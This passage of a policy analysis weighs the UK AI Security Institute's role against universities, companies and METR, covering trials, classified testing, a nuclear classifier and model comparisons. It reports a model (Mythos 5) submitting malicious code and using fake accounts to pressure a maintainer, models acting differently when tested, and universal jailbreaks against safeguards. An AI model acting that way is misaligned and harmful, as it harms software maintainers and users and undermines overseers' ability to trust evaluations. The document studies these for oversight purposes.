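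The institute faces the opposite temptation, to neglect findings of no danger, because it exists on account of ministers' belief that advanced AI may be dangerous. It has still published some of these findings. AISI reports that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet, and were no more likely to believe false claims. The RAND trial is another example. But ministers courting AI investment might not welcome evidence that a company's popular product makes people lonely. Kirk and colleagues used an altered Llama model, so their results did little to embarrass any particular company.

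The laboratory trials are the weak part of the institute's record. Active Site published its null result with its code, analysis plan and pages of data, whereas the institute published only a couple of sentences on its more alarming claim about novices. The institute may be justified in keeping the tasks secret, but publishing the sample size and each group's success rate would not help anyone make a weapon. Until it publishes those figures, outsiders should give Active Site's result more weight, while remembering that Active Site tested models from mid-2025.

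### Companies' users and universities' volunteers

Companies can observe far more people than any institute could recruit. Alongside their trial, OpenAI and MIT used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, and surveyed over 4,000 users. It is hard to separate cause from effect by observation alone, but a company can also experiment on its users. If it randomly assigned a million of them, far more than took part in the persuasion trial, to one of two versions of a chatbot, it could reliably detect a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points.

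But a company sees mostly what people do on its own service. It may know that someone asked for advice about leaving a job, but not whether they left or regretted it. It can't easily test a rival's chatbot on the same people, and it doesn't have to publish anything. The institute could gain more by getting access to companies' data than by recruiting larger samples. It has taken a step towards this with a Google DeepMind partnership, which Beaumont says includes sharing data and publishing jointly on topics such as the emotional side of people's relations with AI. Joint publication gives the company some say over what appears.

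Universities can also recruit on a large scale. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students and 42 instructors over three terms. Students are convenient for a trial about teaching, but they are a poor sample of the population. To recruit a more representative sample, a university can use Prolific, as the institute does. The university's own ethics committee can approve the work, and its researchers don't have to justify it to a minister.

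The institute has little comparative advantage in online trials. Its persuasion and reliance trials were useful and well run, but a grant to Oxford could probably have bought something similar and left the institute's staff free for work that outsiders can't do. The case is better for long trials in a laboratory or on simulated computer networks, using several companies' models with the safeguards removed. Those trials are expensive, slow and unlikely to do much for an academic's career, and the existing ones have been too small. Two a year at Active Site's price would cost under $4 million, and the institute could afford even several times that. It could choose the questions, negotiate access to the models and pay an outside group to run the trials. It should commit in advance to publishing the main result, whatever it is.

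## Research that needs secret knowledge

Active Site could run its trial without classified information because the trial tested ordinary laboratory skills on harmless materials. But to find out whether a model would help a particular terrorist group or hostile state, researchers may need facts that only intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have. These organizations share them more readily with other government staff than with a university.

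### What classified knowledge adds

Most serious attacks take several steps, and an attacker who fails at any one of them fails altogether. People who have investigated real attempts often know which step failed. Suppose a plot has three steps, which a group has a 90%, 80% and 5% chance of completing. Its chance of completing all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 3.6%. An AI model that made the first two steps certain would raise this only to 5%. A model that didn't help with those steps but raised the third to 25% would raise it to 18%. Testers who relied on public sources might concentrate on the first two steps, because textbooks describe them best, and wrongly conclude that the first model was more dangerous.

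Testers also need to know what attackers are doing now. A model that explains the third step is little help to a hostile state that has already mastered it, but might be a lot of help to a gang that has just started looking for someone who can do it. Attackers change their plans, so testers need regular contact with intelligence agencies.

Secret knowledge can matter most when testers grade a model's answers. An answer about a weapon may be wrong, correct but available in any library, or correct and able to save a weapons programme years of work. A physicist without a security clearance may be unable to tell these cases apart. The marking scheme for such a test would have to be secret, even though the questions could be public.

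### The institute's security partners

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helps British organisations defend themselves against cyber attacks, so its staff see many real ones. The AI Security Institute works with the NCSC on the threat models behind the institute's cyber tests, so the NCSC's knowledge matters most before anyone writes a test.

The NCSC makes some of its conclusions public. NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that in November 2026 it warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. An outside researcher could reasonably respond by testing models on infrastructure. But to choose the right tests, the researcher would also want to know who was likely to attack and what had stopped them so far.

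The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) belongs to the Ministry of Defence and runs the chemical and biological defence laboratories at Porton Down. The institute names Dstl as a partner but does not describe their joint work. Dstl's scientists would be most useful for judging whether a model's advice on chemical or biological weapons would work.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government bodies, universities and companies. The government launched it in 2024 with £8.22 million and invited industry to add more, according to Security World Market's *UK aims to stay one step ahead*. Plexal, an innovation company that recruits businesses to the partnership, lists GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and the AI institute among the other partners. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the research partners'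 roles. Queen's University Belfast develops and demonstrates AI-based security technology with companies. Oxford studies the security of AI systems, supply chains and how well countries prepare for cyber attacks. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, does research for national security and brings in academics from Britain and allied countries. LASR also helps the AI institute and the NCSC draw up their cyber attack scenarios.

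When the government announced LASR, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* said that the AI institute "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". Both work on cyber attacks, but LASR also works on protecting AI systems from attackers and turning research into products. LASR is evidence that academics can work closely with intelligence agencies without joining the civil service, which weakens the claim that only a state institute can do this research.

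The best argument for giving this research to the institute is that its staff can turn what the agencies know about attackers into tests of AI models. The NCSC and Dstl could hire AI specialists and do this themselves, but each would have to build a team much like the institute's.

### The nuclear classifier

In the best-documented case of a state and a company combining secret knowledge with AI engineering, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and its experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

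Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA started building after a year of testing. It sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA used what it had learned to list signs that a conversation was about building a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that people without access to the underlying secrets could use it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, tested it on invented prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them and suggested changes.

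| | NNSA and the national laboratories | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | A year of testing, the list of warning signs, example prompts, checks on the results | The models, the classifier, hundreds of invented test prompts |
| Kept secret | Classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | Users' conversations |

Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic didn't have to show the government what its customers had written, and the NNSA didn't have to reveal why a particular question was dangerous.

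In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300, so perhaps 80 or 90 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still produce no false alarms in the test.

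Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing that it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rate for real conversations.

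The NNSA's year of testing was research, not just advice, and the list of warning signs would probably have been worse without it. But the NNSA left the engineering to the company, which had the engineers and could run the classifier on its own users' conversations. If the government had built and run the classifier itself, it would have had to read those conversations. For classifiers of this kind, the government should test models and decide which answers are dangerous, and the company should build them.

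The case is weaker evidence that a general AI institute is best placed to do such research. The knowledge came from an agency that has worked on nuclear weapons for decades, and Anthropic's account describes no role for the American AI safety institute in the project. In Britain, bodies such as Dstl hold similar knowledge, and they could also work directly with companies.

An institute could still make such projects easier to set up. Anthropic found that the hardest part was "bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private AI company", rather than anything technical. Five companies working directly with three agencies would need 15 agreements, but only eight if each company and agency had one with the institute. The institute could also write test prompts that the company had never seen and use them to try to get past the finished classifier. The NNSA checked the results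 of Anthropic's test, but Anthropic generated the prompts itself.

### Who needs a clearance, and who can check the work

Thurnherr and colleagues point out that many evaluations need no security clearance, and that some employees of private firms can get one. But they say large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible when it involves the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. So there are some evaluations that only a government can develop, though fairly few.

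Some research uses no secrets but still produces results that nobody should publish. A team using only public journals could find out exactly where an AI model would most help someone make a pathogen. A university could do this work if it had secure computers and an agreement on what to publish, so the need to keep results secret doesn't by itself mean that government staff must do the research.

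This matters for judging the institute's work on *dual-use science* (science that people can use for good or harm), one of its six main areas of risk research. The public agenda omits the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work depends on classified information and how much uses public information that becomes dangerous when combined. If most of it relies on public information, the institute could pay trusted outside groups to do more of it.

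Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In July 2026 Anthropic published weaknesses that its researchers had found with an AI model in two cryptographic methods (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) how outsiders can check such claims. Sometimes they can run the code to see whether the attack works. For subtler results a computer can check a proof, but human experts still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. If a result is secret, only people with clearances can do these checks, and they may all have learned the subject in the same few laboratories.

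A state institute can reduce this problem without revealing anything dangerous. It could have Dstl repeat some of the institute's biological tests without seeing the first results. It could also publish whether its classified tests rank models in the same order as tests built from public sources. If the rankings usually match, the institute could reserve its staff with security clearance for the most worrying models.

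Researchers with security clearance are scarce. Vetting takes time and is harder for people who have lived in Britain only briefly, which is a serious limitation in a field that recruits worldwide. Secret work also leaves scientists with few publications to show for several years' effort, which hurts their prospects if they later want a university job. The institute therefore gives up a lot when it puts a cleared researcher on a project that an uncleared one could do.

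### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In the nuclear case, the government had the secrets and the company had only the AI model, but AI companies have also discovered secrets themselves. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, that American officials want everyone to adopt.

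Three days earlier, American security agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States and protects its most sensitive networks, had also asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography work, and all three had done so, according to a Reuters report (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026).

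Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the companies' joint statement endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies could carry on.

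Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes the harm the secrecy caused. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on the newer cryptographic standards, and within about a week outside cryptographers had judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use. They could not assess the secret findings in the same way. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised not to discuss them, so everyone else relied on guesses from social media. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's civilian standards agency, named no affected algorithms. Organisations that don't know which algorithms are broken may rush to replace them all, and Soghoian warns that a hurried change can itself bring down important systems.

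Publishing the attacks would have been worse, at least until people had time to protect themselves. But the government could have let a few independent cryptographers study the findings and say publicly how serious they were.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but referred questions about its origin to the NSA. The AI institute may have known about it separately, but the information Whitehouse described came through an intelligence alliance rather than the institute's agreements with AI companies.

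Checking such a discovery requires mathematicians who specialise in codes, and in Britain most of those with clearances probably work at GCHQ. VandeHei considers the NSA the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an encryption crisis. The AI institute would gain little by trying to build a rival team.

The institute could instead measure how good AI models are at finding such weaknesses. Its staff could test the models on methods that cryptographers have already broken, or on ones built with deliberate flaws, so that a model's success would not create a new danger. They could also check the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

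Ministers would also want to know how soon anyone could download a model with the same ability. If open-weight models caught up in cryptography as quickly as the institute found they had in other cyber skills, the ability could spread long before the end of 2030, the NCSC's deadline for moving the highest-priority systems to the new standards. It might spread more slowly if breaking encryption needs a great deal of computing power, as VandeHei reports the companies think. The institute could test the companies' estimate without knowing the details of the secret findings.

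A civilian institute can also give ministers advice that an intelligence agency is poorly placed to give. The NSA and GCHQ both protect their own country's communications and read other people's, so they may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than public safety requires. Soghoian wants the civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA, to speak for the American government on encryption. The British institute doesn't have this conflict of interest because it doesn't break codes, but it works closely with GCHQ and would need staff with security clearance to challenge GCHQ's views.

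The NSA's proposals could make all of this harder. Sources told Reuters that some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work. If the rules also covered tests of unreleased American models, they could exclude British staff from that research, even those with high-level British clearances.

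## Comparing models from rival companies

Supporters of a state programme count the ability to compare rival companies' models before release among its main advantages, but British staff could no longer make these comparisons if they lost access to unreleased American models. A minister who hears that OpenAI's new model can break into a company network will want to know whether Anthropic's and Google's can too. If only one can, the minister can talk to that company, but if all of them can, hospitals and banks need a warning.

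### Why companies struggle to do it

A company can pay to use a rival's released model, but it can't normally test one that the rival is still developing. Companies closely guard what they know about their own models, even when they give outsiders access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

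A company also has an interest in the result. Its engineers know how to get the best out of their own model and gain nothing by working as hard on a competitor's. Even if they were fair, customers would have good reason to doubt a test won by the company that ran it.

Rivals can still do some of this work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with misuse, while a third, o3, behaved at least as well as its own.

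But the exercise covered only two companies, and each chose its own tests. OpenAI said it did not aim for an exact comparison, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own models far better. Each company tested only models the other had already released, so the results came too late to affect a decision to release.

### What a fair comparison requires

Testers have to give every model the same tasks, but scores also depend on how many attempts each model gets. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. One company gives its model a single attempt and reports a score of 30%. The other allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its model scores 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%.

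A model's score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into setting it up. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best setup, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a given score. A tester who did this for one company's model but not another's could report a large difference between two models of equal ability.

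Testers can give every model the same setup, which takes little work but favours whichever model it suits. They can instead look for the best setup for each model, as a determined attacker would, but this may take weeks per model and makes it hard to show that they put equal effort into each one. For most comparisons the same setup is probably the better choice, provided the testers publish it.

Computing power is hard to equalise between models because the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt to break into a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. Equal token limits show which model is more capable, but they may not show which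 is more useful to a criminal with $85, who could make one attempt with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek.

Testers also need the same level of access to each model. If one company switches off its safeguards for the test and another leaves them on, the second model may look less capable only because it refused to try. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only for the test. If only one company allowed this, testers would probably find more problems in its model than in its rivals' models, and the company would look worse for having cooperated.

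A government institute can ask every company for the same terms, but it can't make them agree. AISI acknowledges that it often can't train a company's model further, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build a special setup for each model. It may therefore underestimate what models can do.

### What the institute found

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 pooled the institute's tests of more than 30 models over two years. The best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025. The report estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and two models released that spring did better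 still.

The report's comparison of safeguards is more interesting because it covered models from several companies. The institute's experts attacked two leading models, released six months apart, until they found a *universal jailbreak* for each, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes with a method that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Simple, widely known attacks still worked on other recent models.

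The institute found almost no sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public competition that it ran with the security firm Gray Swan AI, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute concluded that protection depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it. This is useful for a minister to know because it means that companies with weak safeguards could improve them by putting in more work.

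In July 2026 the institute published its comparison of open-weight and closed models, which put two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. Its staff gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which the institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

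| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Behind Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and many short tasks. But a criminal would have to carry out a whole attack, and the network test is closer to that than the short tasks are.

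Measuring the gap between models in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. A month or two earlier, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It had also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in three of ten attempts, broken into a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

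The 4 to 7 months therefore measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, not how long they will take to match Mythos. If they don't match it until February 2027, the gap for that level of skill will be ten months. AISI makes the same point more briefly, but ministers could easily miss it and plan as though they had half a year.

### Naming the models

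The Trends Report did not name the models or companies it compared. AISI explained that it wanted to show broad trends rather than rank developers. The omission matters little for the cyber results, because the best models of 2025 were well known, but it matters a great deal for the safeguard results. A hospital choosing between two AI systems, a journalist or a shareholder would like to know which system's safeguards failed in 10 minutes. Leaving out the names also spared companies with weak safeguards embarrassment and denied those with strong ones credit for their work.

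Naming a weak model would also tell criminals which one to attack. That is a good reason to delay naming it while the company repairs it, but not to keep it anonymous permanently, especially when the 10-minute attack was already public. The institute could give the company a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix the flaw before publishing, as security researchers often do.

In 2026 the institute named models much more often. The open-weight study names every model it compares, and the August incident report named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the worst offender. The study also publishes its task numbers and token limits, so outsiders can judge how fair the comparison was.

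### What other testers have been given

Nobody needs a government's help to compare models that are already on sale. In the Trends Report, the institute estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis and from METR, not its own tests. Another study, summarised by 4o4-ai from Jack Clark's newsletter, used seven public sets of cyber tasks and 291 new tasks timed by ten security professionals. It found that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed models, in the middle of the institute's later range. The Decoder reports that the American government's testing centre has also found Chinese models consistently behind American ones. The result is more trustworthy when several groups using different tasks reach similar answers, but it is also harder to argue that the institute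 is needed for this comparison.

Early access is rarer, though it isn't reserved for governments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The case for a state programme relies on this kind of comparison, but METR, a non-profit, made this one.

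In some respects METR now sees more than the institute appears to. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) used the internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

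Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. This is a strong argument for letting an outside body, though not necessarily a state one, see what companies withhold. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions.

The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks later, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

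METR's reviews examine one company in depth, while a comparison requires the same depth at several. If Google and OpenAI gave METR similar access, it could probably compare the companies better than the institute can. METR would still have to leave out anything that might help one company catch up with another, which could be most of the evidence left after Anthropic's redactions.

AISI advertises "priority access to top models", but METR has had early access too. The clearest example of companies giving a state special access is the early access to Mythos in April, which was an advantage over other governments rather than over non-profits. METR can't easily match the institute's combination of access to unreleased models from several companies and secret knowledge of real attackers. That combination matters for comparisons involving weapons and serious cyber attacks. For most other comparisons,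 the institute's advantage is its size and official standing.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had limited the model to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

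On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

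The Americans said they wanted to make sure their own systems were secure before partners received the models. An official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But in April the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless US agencies had already finished their own review.

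On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Companies could again give Britain early access without displeasing the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) predicted that this would start a new fight.

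The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption seems to come from the gap between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal. Once Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models were on sale, the institute could test them as a customer, late and with the safeguards on, but it could not buy Mythos 5.1.

An interruption does more damage to comparisons than to tests of single models, because a comparison needs every company to cooperate. If each of three companies has a 90% chance of sharing any given new model, and they decide independently, the institute can test each company's model 90% of the time but compare all three only 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%, of the time. If one government can speak for all three, their decisions are no longer independent. The institute might then get all three models more often,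 but a single refusal could also leave it with none of them, as nearly happened in September.

### Legal powers in Europe

The European Commission is less dependent on goodwill because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

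These powers would solve some of the British institute's problems. A company could not refuse a test because the last one had embarrassed it, and the Commission could in principle insist on the same access to every company's model. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission is therefore much better placed to examine a model that Europeans can already use than one still inside a laboratory, where the institute's voluntary access is most valuable.

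Such legal powers work well when a company is reluctant but poorly when the American government is, and they would not have got Britain access to Mythos 5.1 either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling this one there. If a British law conflicted with a request from the White House, a company might also delay its launch in Britain.

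### Whether goodwill softens the findings

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The institute is better staffed, with more than a hundred technical staff and public funding. Social ties are somewhat less of a problem for it, although some of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But its authority is as easy to revoke as METR's, and the US government can also interrupt its access.

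Companies' goodwill can still give the institute a comparative advantage while it lasts. If companies will show an unreleased model to the institute and not to a university, the institute should test it. But it is risky to build a programme that is useless without that access. The open-weight study is safer because anyone can download the open models and pay for most of the closed ones. A university could also do that study, though, so the institute's most distinctive comparisons are the ones that depend most on the companies' permission.

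Because the institute depends on companies' permission, it also has a reason not to offend them. That may be why it kept the safeguards results anonymous, though it may also have been worried about helping criminals.

The evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. On 23 October, 12 days after the reported reversal in Washington, the institute published a detailed account of what had gone wrong with Mythos 5 in July. The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.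 Models from other companies did similar things, but Mythos 5 was the worst.

Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models had behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. An institute anxious to please Anthropic could easily have accepted the more comfortable explanation, that training had improved.

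Anthropic first withheld a model about a month after the institute's August report on Mythos 5, but American policy is a better explanation than retaliation for the report. The White House made the same request of OpenAI as of Anthropic, although OpenAI's model had done much better in the report, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside a group of American organisations.

July's incident is also a poor test of the institute's independence, because the institute's own mistakes were already public and it could hardly have kept quiet about the model. It would be more likely to soften its findings in an ordinary pre-release test, where nobody outside would know what it had left out. METR addresses this problem by stating at the top of each review what the company was entitled to remove and whether it removed anything important. The institute could include the same statement in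 every comparison it publishes, and list the companies that refused to take part.

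## Long-term research without commercial pressure

Much alignment research doesn't require access to unreleased models, so developers can't interrupt it by withholding them. It may also take years to produce anything useful. Supporters of a state programme argue that a government institute can wait that long because it has no product to sell. Their argument holds only if companies neglect such research and governments are more patient than companies.

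### What companies choose to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even when answers are hard to judge | 31 |
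| Interpretability | Work out what is going on inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Find and reduce any tendency to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | Get models to report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with proofs | 2 |
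| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | Make simple examples of deceptive AI to try safety methods on | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm that a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Safety research can help a company by improving its reputation, satisfying regulators or making its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have much less reason to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and warned that these areas might progress slowly without outside money or effort.

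The count leaves out research the companies didn't publish, and it ends in mid-2024. It also groups some very different research together. The human feedback category includes *debate*, a method in which two AI models argue and a person judges who is right. Delaney and colleagues thought debate was too undeveloped to help with products then on sale, so a company had less to gain from it than from the rating method. The total of 31 papers doesn't show how many were about debate.

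A later count is more favorable to the companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025, classifies 255 of 1,272 company papers on generative AI (20%) as safety and reliability research, compared with 438 of 3,140 university papers (14%). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and published little on what happens after a model is released. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't keep companies from working on alignment, though it may limit which kinds of alignment research they do.

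Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until 2026, once believed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls that view "a bad take". He says companies are the best place for work that needs full access to the most advanced models, and their staff come to think of that work as the safety research that matters. He also attributes the view to cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". Neither is a commercial pressure, and groupthink can also affect a government institute or a university department.

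Companies sometimes delay or shelve models for safety reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. Both companies also employ alignment researchers, and Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. But a six-week delay gives a company time to work on its next model, which is the kind of safety research it has most reason to do anyway.

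Companies can also neglect a research area only temporarily. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, but they didn't list it among the three approaches they expected companies to keep neglecting. When the institute began its control research, no developer had control defences in place, so its staff had to simulate defences and attack those. Irving writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor their models for signs of misbehaviour. The institute began its research before the companies introduced these systems, but this doesn't show that they acted because of it.

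### What the alignment team studies

The AI Security Institute's alignment team set out to find ways of keeping AI systems honest even when they are much more capable than people. The institute says it started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide its other flaws, and because an honest one could help with the rest of alignment research without secretly sabotaging it.

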